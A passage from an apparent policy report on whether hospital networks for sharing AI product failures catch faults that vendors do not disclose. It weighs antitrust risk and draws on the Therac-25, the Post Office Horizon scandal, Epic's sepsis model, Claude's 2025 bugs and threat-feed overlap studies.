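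Most of the politicians involved support a long renewal of the Act. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it by ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants limits on the government's contacts with social media companies in return for his support. A network for AI failures should not base its legal plan on this Act, because it covers few of the reports and might expire within days.

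### Six messages from the forty hospitals

Suppose some of the forty hospitals compete for patients and staff. Here is how a cautious lawyer might sort six messages that members want to send to the group:

| Message | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The tool got the warfarin dose wrong in 3 of 20 runs. Script attached." | Safe | It is a technical fact, and each hospital can decide what to do |
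| "The errors stopped when we disconnected the medication list." | Safe | It is advice about a setting |
| "We pay $110 a month for each doctor." | Doubtful | Prices help buyers to coordinate, though sharing them is not always illegal |
| "We will stop using it in January. What about you?" | Doubtful | The hospital made its own decision, but the question invites the others to match it |
| "Let us all cancel until they fix it." | Unsafe | It proposes a boycott |
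| "It saves so much typing that we will freeze our typists' pay next year. Will you?" | Unsafe | It invites rival employers to coordinate wages |

The message about price may be legal. Public bodies often have to publish their contracts, and the GovAI Coalition's members share theirs openly. Hospitals can negotiate through a purchasing group that has taken legal advice. But the price doesn't help anyone find a wrong dose, so the easiest course is to leave it out of the network for sharing failures.

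The hospital that plans to stop in January can rewrite its message as "We stopped using the tool for patients on warfarin on 12 November, after finding three wrong doses." Other hospitals need to know how seriously it took the fault, and they don't need to promise anything in return.

The email an angry doctor is most likely to send is "Let us all cancel." If twenty-five hospitals then cancel, each for its own good reasons, the vendor's lawyer will show that email to the jury. The chair should reply to everybody on the same day that the network does not make joint purchasing decisions and that each member must decide alone. The chair should also keep the email, because deleting it would make things worse.

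### Is antitrust fear mostly an excuse?

Official answers to plans for sharing information have been consistently favourable. The Department of Justice approved the securities firms' plan in July 1998 and a similar one a month later (*Justice Department Approves Plan by National Association of Manufacturers*, 1998). In 2000 it approved an exchange of cybersecurity information among electricity companies, on condition that they did not discuss prices, purchasing or future products. It also approved TruSTAR in 2014. Most of the companies that courts and regulators have punished were exchanging prices, wages or production plans.

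Experience with the 2015 Act also suggests that antitrust is not the main obstacle. The Act removed most of the legal risk from sharing threat information, yet in 2018 hardly any participants in Automated Indicator Sharing contributed anything. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing while the Act's future was uncertain. A hospital that cites antitrust law as its reason for not sharing may be giving a more respectable reason than its real one, such as fear of being sued by a patient or of upsetting its vendor.

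But companies seem to worry about the law even when officials tell them not to. When President Clinton signed a law on the Year 2000 date problem in October 1998, he noted that the Department of Justice had already said competitors could share solutions (Clinton (1998), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Congress still added a temporary antitrust exemption that did not cover boycotts or price-fixing. The exemption may reflect good lobbying as much as real fear. Daniel also thought uncertainty over the 2015 Act might have discouraged organisations that were new to sharing. This matters because nearly every member of a network for AI failures would be new to sharing.

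Lawyers may also confuse failure reports with a separate dispute about AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down AI. Such an agreement could limit what customers can buy. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Hospitals that exchange a script do not limit anyone's product, so they don't need an exemption, and asking for one could make a simple activity look suspicious.

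Most experts who discussed the AI companies' plans in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, as the steel companies did with plastic pipes.

On balance, antitrust law is a poor reason to withhold a report of a wrong dose, but uncertainty about it could easily delay a new network by a few months while forty legal departments each form an opinion. One lawyer could write a page of rules for all of them, based on the 1998 safeguards, and attend the first few calls. The network could also ask the Department of Justice for a letter of its own, but it shouldn't wait for the letter before sending its first alert. A letter may take a while, as one of the Chamber's experts implied by calling for "prompt (!)"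 replies to such requests, and it would not stop a vendor from suing.

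## Do networks catch what vendor reporting misses?

If the forty hospitals set up a network, they will want to know whether it finds faults that the vendor would not have told them about. The number of alerts is not enough to show this, because a network could send out fifty a year and have copied all of them from the vendor's own notices.

A network catches a failure when its members together establish it before the vendor discloses it to customers, or when the vendor never discloses it. Establishing a failure takes evidence that others can check, such as a script that reproduces a wrong dose or matching records from two hospitals. Widespread suspicion isn't enough. Admitting a fault only to the hospital that complained doesn't count as disclosure.

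| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Catch | Two hospitals reproduce the wrong dose in November, and the vendor tells customers in January |
| Repeat | The vendor tells customers in November, and the network forwards the notice |
| False alarm | The network warns of wrong doses, but one hospital's own typing mistake caused them |
| Miss | An auditor finds a fault that members had lived with for a year |

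A member's report that repeats a vendor's notice can still protect patients, because the vendor may have sent the notice to someone who has since left the hospital. But it is not evidence that members know anything the vendor hasn't disclosed.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test of whether networks catch what vendor reporting misses needs a comparison group and an independent way of finding failures. Counting the faults a network caught is not enough, because the vendor might have disclosed them a week later anyway, and nobody knows how many faults both the network and the vendor missed.

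Suppose a foundation picks 60 AI products that hospitals use and sets up a customers' network for 30 of them, chosen at random. It has to choose among products rather than hospitals, because a hospital inside a network would phone its neighbour outside. After two years, auditors search stored outputs from all 60 products for failures and look up when customers first heard of each one. (If they searched during the trial, they would have to warn somebody about any wrong dose they found, which would spoil the comparison.)

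If customers heard of 30% of failures within three months without a network and 50% with one, the auditors would need about 90 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more than that because customers often learn about several faults in one product at once.

Nobody seems to have run a trial like this, for AI or for any older technology. The evidence consists of histories of particular products and a few studies that compare sources of information.

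### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with radiation. Its manufacturer, AECL, belonged to the Canadian government. Hospitals had only eleven of the machines, according to Leveson, in *Medical Devices*. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed from letters, lawsuits and government records what AECL told the hospitals that asked about them:

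| Hospital and date of AECL's answer | Earlier overdoses elsewhere | AECL's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | None known | The machine could not have malfunctioned in the way the hospital suspected |
| Yakima, Washington, February 1986 | Marietta, and Hamilton in Ontario | The machine could not have caused the injury, and there had apparently been no similar ones |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | Marietta, Hamilton and Yakima | AECL knew of no overdoses, as the hospital's physicist recalls it |

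AECL certainly knew about Hamilton, because it had sent an engineer there. It blamed a faulty switch, modified the machines and told customers that the changes had made them at least 100,000 times safer. Yakima's staff later gave that figure as a reason they had not suspected the machine. They had instead X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin.

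The Tyler overdose happened after an operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected the mistake. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the fault and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April 1986. Four days later it overdosed another patient, who died within three weeks.

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then took the machine out of service and worked through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the machine gave an overdose if somebody edited the prescription fast enough. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained how fast to type.

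Hager established the fault before the vendor disclosed it, but he did so at one hospital, without a network. The Therac-20, an older machine, provides a better example of a network catching a fault. Its users heard about Tyler informally from Therac-25 users and began to check their own machines. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, found nothing at first, but then noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. The students edited prescriptions in unusual ways, and some of those edits triggered the same bug. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate hardware that blocked the beam. Borger told the FDA, which warned other users. Leveson says AECL's quality assurance manager had apparently not known that the two machines shared this code.

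Therac-25 users held their first group meeting in August 1986. According to Leveson and Turner, they complained about a "lack of information propagation", and AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours. At a second meeting, in March 1987, users, regulators and the company went through all six accidents and agreed on a course of action in one day. Leveson and Turner report that AECL adopted three of the hardware changes users had asked for but refused to show them its source code. Leveson thinks pressure from the group was important in getting the machine fixed.

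However, the group missed a different bug, which caused another overdose at Yakima in January 1987, five months after the group's first meeting. Tim Still, the physicist at Marietta, had asked in the group's newsletter whether the machine relied too much on software for safety, so users had identified the general weakness but not the bug. Yakima's staff re-examined their patient from 1985 only after this accident, and concluded that the machine had overdosed her too.

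Eleven hospitals had a Therac-25, so any one of them could have reached all the others with ten phone calls. If they had held a monthly call from the autumn of 1985, three of them could have mentioned an unexplained burn by February 1986, a month before the first overdose at Tyler. That would probably have made the others doubt AECL's assurances.

Hospitals using an AI note-taker are in a harder position than those that used the Therac-25. The product may have thousands of customers, and the vendor can change it overnight. Radiation burned the Therac-25's victims badly enough for staff to look for a cause, whereas a wrong dose of warfarin in a note looks normal. The Tyler hospital also had the machine in its own building, and a physicist who could experiment on it for as long as necessary. But a note-taker is easier to test in one respect, because anyone can read a script aloud to it.

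### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Self-employed operators run most British post offices. From 1999 the Post Office required them to use Horizon, an accounting system it bought from Fujitsu. The Post Office behaved like a vendor towards the branches, because it ran the main helpline and decided what to tell operators about faults. Bugs sometimes made money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that operators repay it, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

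The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses. It also found that some Post Office staff, including senior staff, knew this or should have known. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and about 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation by mid-2025.

Maureen McKelvey, whom a jury acquitted in 2006, ran a Post Office branch in Northern Ireland and reported shortfalls most weeks. She says Post Office employees told her that nobody else was having problems, but she "didn't believe them for one minute". Many other operators believed this, or at least could not disprove it. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Case Illustrations*, a large number of operators who contacted the helpdesk complained of being made to feel they were the only one.

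Alan Bates ran a Post Office branch in Llandudno, Wales. *First Witness Statement of Alan Bates* (Bates, 2024) describes how Horizon showed more than £6,000 missing when he balanced the branch's weekly accounts in December 2000. He worked through printed till receipts many metres long and traced about £5,000 of it to entries the system had duplicated. The Post Office pressed him for £1,041.86 of the rest, then wrote it off in March 2002 without explaining why. A document published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry points out that the Post Office's letter referred to "all such cases", which suggests there were others. Bates and his assistants made 507 calls to the helpline in less than four years, 85 of them about Horizon and balancing the accounts. The Post Office ended his contract in November 2003.

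Operators already had a national federation, and its local secretary told Bates that many others were having similar problems. The federation therefore had the information it needed to catch the failures in the early 2000s. But it supported the Post Office's position on Horizon, and a judge later found that the Post Office effectively controlled it. According to Evans's *Post Office inquiry*, Bates told the Inquiry about an operator who said the federation had escorted him out of a meeting after he raised problems with Horizon. A users' group that depends on the vendor can be worse than none, because people assume someone is already looking into their complaints.

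Bates set up the group that became the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance (High Court, 2019), which the Inquiry dates to 2009. About 555 operators then sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 the court found numerous problems with Horizon and ruled for the operators, according to *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020), written by the operators' barristers.

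The network caught this failure, since users established it together while the Post Office denied it. But the ruling came 19 years after Bates's first shortfall and ten years after operators formed the alliance. The Post Office kept prosecuting people in England and Wales for four of those ten years.

The Post Office admitted errors in Horizon but still did not share them openly with operators. Computer Weekly reported that during the first trial, Post Office director Angela van den Bogerd accepted that Horizon had made mistakes but said the Post Office did not necessarily have to tell operators. Months after a judgment against the Post Office, operators were still not hearing about all known errors, according to its article *Subpostmasters still in the dark about live Horizon errors*.

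The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published its full account of who knew what. It was writing that part of its report at the end of 2025, according to its *End of year newsletter* (2025). Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible publication date and called even that unlikely.

Unlike the note-taker's failures, Horizon's were immediately noticeable to operators. A branch can hardly overlook a shortfall of several thousand pounds, so the capture rate must have been high. Operators also had much less power than hospitals do. The Post Office could take away their livelihood and prosecute them, while an AI vendor is unlikely to do worse than sue or refuse to renew a contract. And because some operators do steal, theft was a plausible explanation for each shortfall.

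A hospital can check a drug dose against the prescription, but Bates could not see the transaction data that would have explained his shortfall. Deployers are in much the same position when only the vendor holds the logs. If the vendor tells them nobody else has complained, they should ask other customers before believing it.

### Epic's sepsis predictor

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic sells hospitals a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. The AUC is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it.

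Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked this at the University of Michigan's hospital. They used 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUC of only 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, they got these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Stays |
|---|---|---|---|
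| **Sepsis** | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| **No sepsis** | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Of the 843 sepsis patients it did flag, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, so doctors already suspected sepsis in most of the 843.

Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as hospitals are meant to do before using it. Different definitions of sepsis could also explain part of the gap. But a hospital that had relied on Epic's figures would have expected a much better tool than the one Michigan tested.

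Michigan could not tell from its own patients whether its results were unusual. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in one network and found that accuracy varied between them and tended to be worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once (*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US*). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across published studies of the first version. Epic's own figures were at the top of the range others found.

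*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which learns from each hospital's own patients. This fits both Epic's argument that the model has to suit the hospital and the critics' argument that hospitals should not have used the old version without local checks.

The new version seems to be better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and gives AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. But performance still varied a lot between institutions, and staff still got many alerts, most of them for patients without sepsis. The researchers sensibly advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients, but hundreds of hospitals use it, and many of them could save work by sharing a method and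 comparing results. They would have to agree whether to assess every score or only the highest from each stay, because the model rescores each patient repeatedly and the two methods can give different results.

Customers found out that the first version could perform much worse than Epic's figures suggested, which Epic had not told them. This comes close to a network catching what vendor reporting missed, but the evidence spread through medical journals, and slowly. The last patients in Wong and colleagues' study were in hospital in October 2019, and the paper appeared in June 2021. Epic's new version followed 17 months later.

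The failure was so common that a single hospital could have noticed it in an afternoon. If it had looked up 50 patients with sepsis and found that only 17 had triggered an alert, it could have been fairly confident that the model was catching between 22% and 48% of cases. Hospitals need to pool reports to find a fault that occurs once in 20,000 letters, but for a fault this common they only need somebody to check and tell the others. Few hospitals seem to do such checks, and in ECRI's survey 35% of respondents were unsure whether they had seen an incorrect AI output in the past year.

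### Claude's decline in 2025

The three bugs that worsened Claude's answers in August and September 2025 are a more recent test, because users complained before Anthropic explained them. According to Anthropic's September 2025 account, a fault began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers on 5 August. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

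Anthropic said that its evaluations had missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also said that a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. One customer could therefore get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague got good ones, and each could reasonably think the other was mistaken. Members of a network could have compared the times of their bad answers and perhaps seen that they came in clusters.

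Most users who complained in public noticed the failure before Anthropic disclosed it but did not establish what it was, so they caught it only partially at best. Many suspected that Anthropic was deliberately reducing quality to save money, which the company denied. Anthropic published its explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 came closer, because some users posted examples that others could reproduce. In both cases the vendor eventually published a detailed explanation. A smaller company might have fixed the fault without mentioning it, leaving only the users' evidence.

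Chauvin and colleagues found suspected silent changes in hosted models, which also supports the idea that outsiders can detect what vendors don't disclose. But a change isn't necessarily a failure, and some of those models may have improved.

### Studies that compare sources

Security researchers have come closest to measuring what one source of information adds to another. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the threat feeds sold by two leading security companies. These feeds list indicators, such as the addresses and files that attackers use. Across 22 groups of attackers that both companies said they were tracking, an average of only 2.5% to 4% of a group's indicators appeared in both feeds. When both companies listed the same indicator, one was about a month behind the other on average. The paid feeds also had little in common with four large free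 ones.

A small overlap suggests that nobody sees most of what is happening. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two sources find *a* and *b* faults, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

Suppose the note-taker's vendor announces 20 faults in a year, the hospitals' network finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60 faults. The vendor and the network know of 30 between them, so another 30 would remain undiscovered. The network would have contributed 10 that the vendor did not announce.

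This method assumes that the two sources find faults independently. If the network copies faults from the vendor's notices, *m* is too large and the estimate is too low. The same happens if some faults are so obvious that everyone finds them. If the two sources look in different places, the estimate is too high. This is likely with the security feeds, because the two companies have different customers. The 4% therefore does not mean that attackers have exactly 25 times as many addresses as anybody has found.

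Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, studied a real sharing network. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition was a group of more than 4,000 volunteers who collected web addresses that criminals were using during the pandemic. It published them as a list that anyone could use to block those addresses. The researchers checked how many addresses existing security services already knew about when the coalition listed them:

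| Addresses on the coalition's list | Already known elsewhere |
|---|---|
| All | 58.4% |
| Related to COVID-19 | 25.1% |

About three-quarters of the COVID-19 entries on the coalition's list were new to the services that the researchers checked. This is probably the best measurement of what a volunteer network can add. But only 1.4% to 3.6% of the list was related to COVID-19. The coalition had gathered most of its information from existing industry sources, so its list contained many repeats.

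The volunteers' own reports often didn't get onto the list. To avoid blocking harmless websites, the coalition automatically checked each submission with VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many security companies. This kept false alarms low, but it rejected many addresses that the industry had not yet flagged, which were the ones a volunteer could usefully add. A network of hospitals would make the same mistake if it sent out only the faults that the vendor had confirmed. It should instead ask a second hospital to run the script.

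Comparisons of hospitals' and manufacturers' reports are much rarer. Leveson and Turner cite a study by US congressional auditors, presented in 1989, which found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving devices in hospitals. At the time, only manufacturers and importers had to report. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. The figure suggests that hospitals held much evidence that had not reached the regulator, but it doesn't show how much of that evidence a network could have used.

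No published study seems to match reports of AI failures held by patient safety organisations (PSOs) with manufacturers' reports of the same events. Such a study would be difficult because PSOs must keep their reports confidential and often remove the details that would let a researcher match them. It would be worth doing even for a few products, since manufacturers' reports to the FDA often arrive months late and a network might reveal failures sooner just by reporting on time.

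### The case against networks

Vendors sometimes find faults that no customer has reported. This probably explains some of the cases in which Ren and colleagues found no public report for a recalled AI medical device. A network of customers might have had no evidence to share in those cases.

False alarms also take up more time in a network, because every member has to respond to them. Suppose the forty hospitals receive 50 alerts a year, 30 of them false, and each hospital spends four hours checking each alert. The false alerts would take up 4,800 hours a year across the network. With that time, the hospitals could each compare about 200 letters a month with patients' records, which would be a better use of it. A network with many false alarms could therefore make its members less safe, even if it also caught some real failures.

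A network can have the evidence and still fail to use it. The postal operators' federation knew that many members had problems with Horizon. The nuclear industry had circulated warnings about leaking acid long before workers found the hole at Davis-Besse. More reports would have made little difference in either case, because the organisations did not act on the ones they had.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. People know about the Therac-25 and Horizon because patients died in the first case, Post Office branch operators went to prison in the second, and lawyers and investigators obtained the documents. Suppose vendors promptly disclosed 950 faults out of 1,000. Almost every well-known scandal would still come from the other 50, and anyone who studied only scandals would conclude that vendors rarely disclose faults. Famous cases also leave out networks that met for years and found nothing,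 because those networks don't lead to public inquiries.

The bias also hides successes. If two pharmacists discover a fault while talking on the phone and warn their colleagues before anyone is hurt, hardly anyone will write about it. The histories of the Therac-25, Horizon and Three Mile Island are mainly about what happened when users could not share evidence effectively. They are strong evidence that isolation can be dangerous, but weaker evidence that a network with a website, dues and paid analysts would have prevented the harm.

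The forty hospitals could collect better evidence about their own network at very little cost. For each fault, the analyst would record when a member first noticed it, when the network sent its alert, when the vendor first knew, and when the vendor told customers. The vendor may refuse to say when it first knew, but the other three dates are enough to show whether the network caught the fault itself or repeated a vendor notice. The analyst should also log every vendor notice and audit finding that the network had missed. If nearly all the alerts over two years were repeats, the hospitals could close the network, subscribe to the vendor's notices and spend the money on checking letters.
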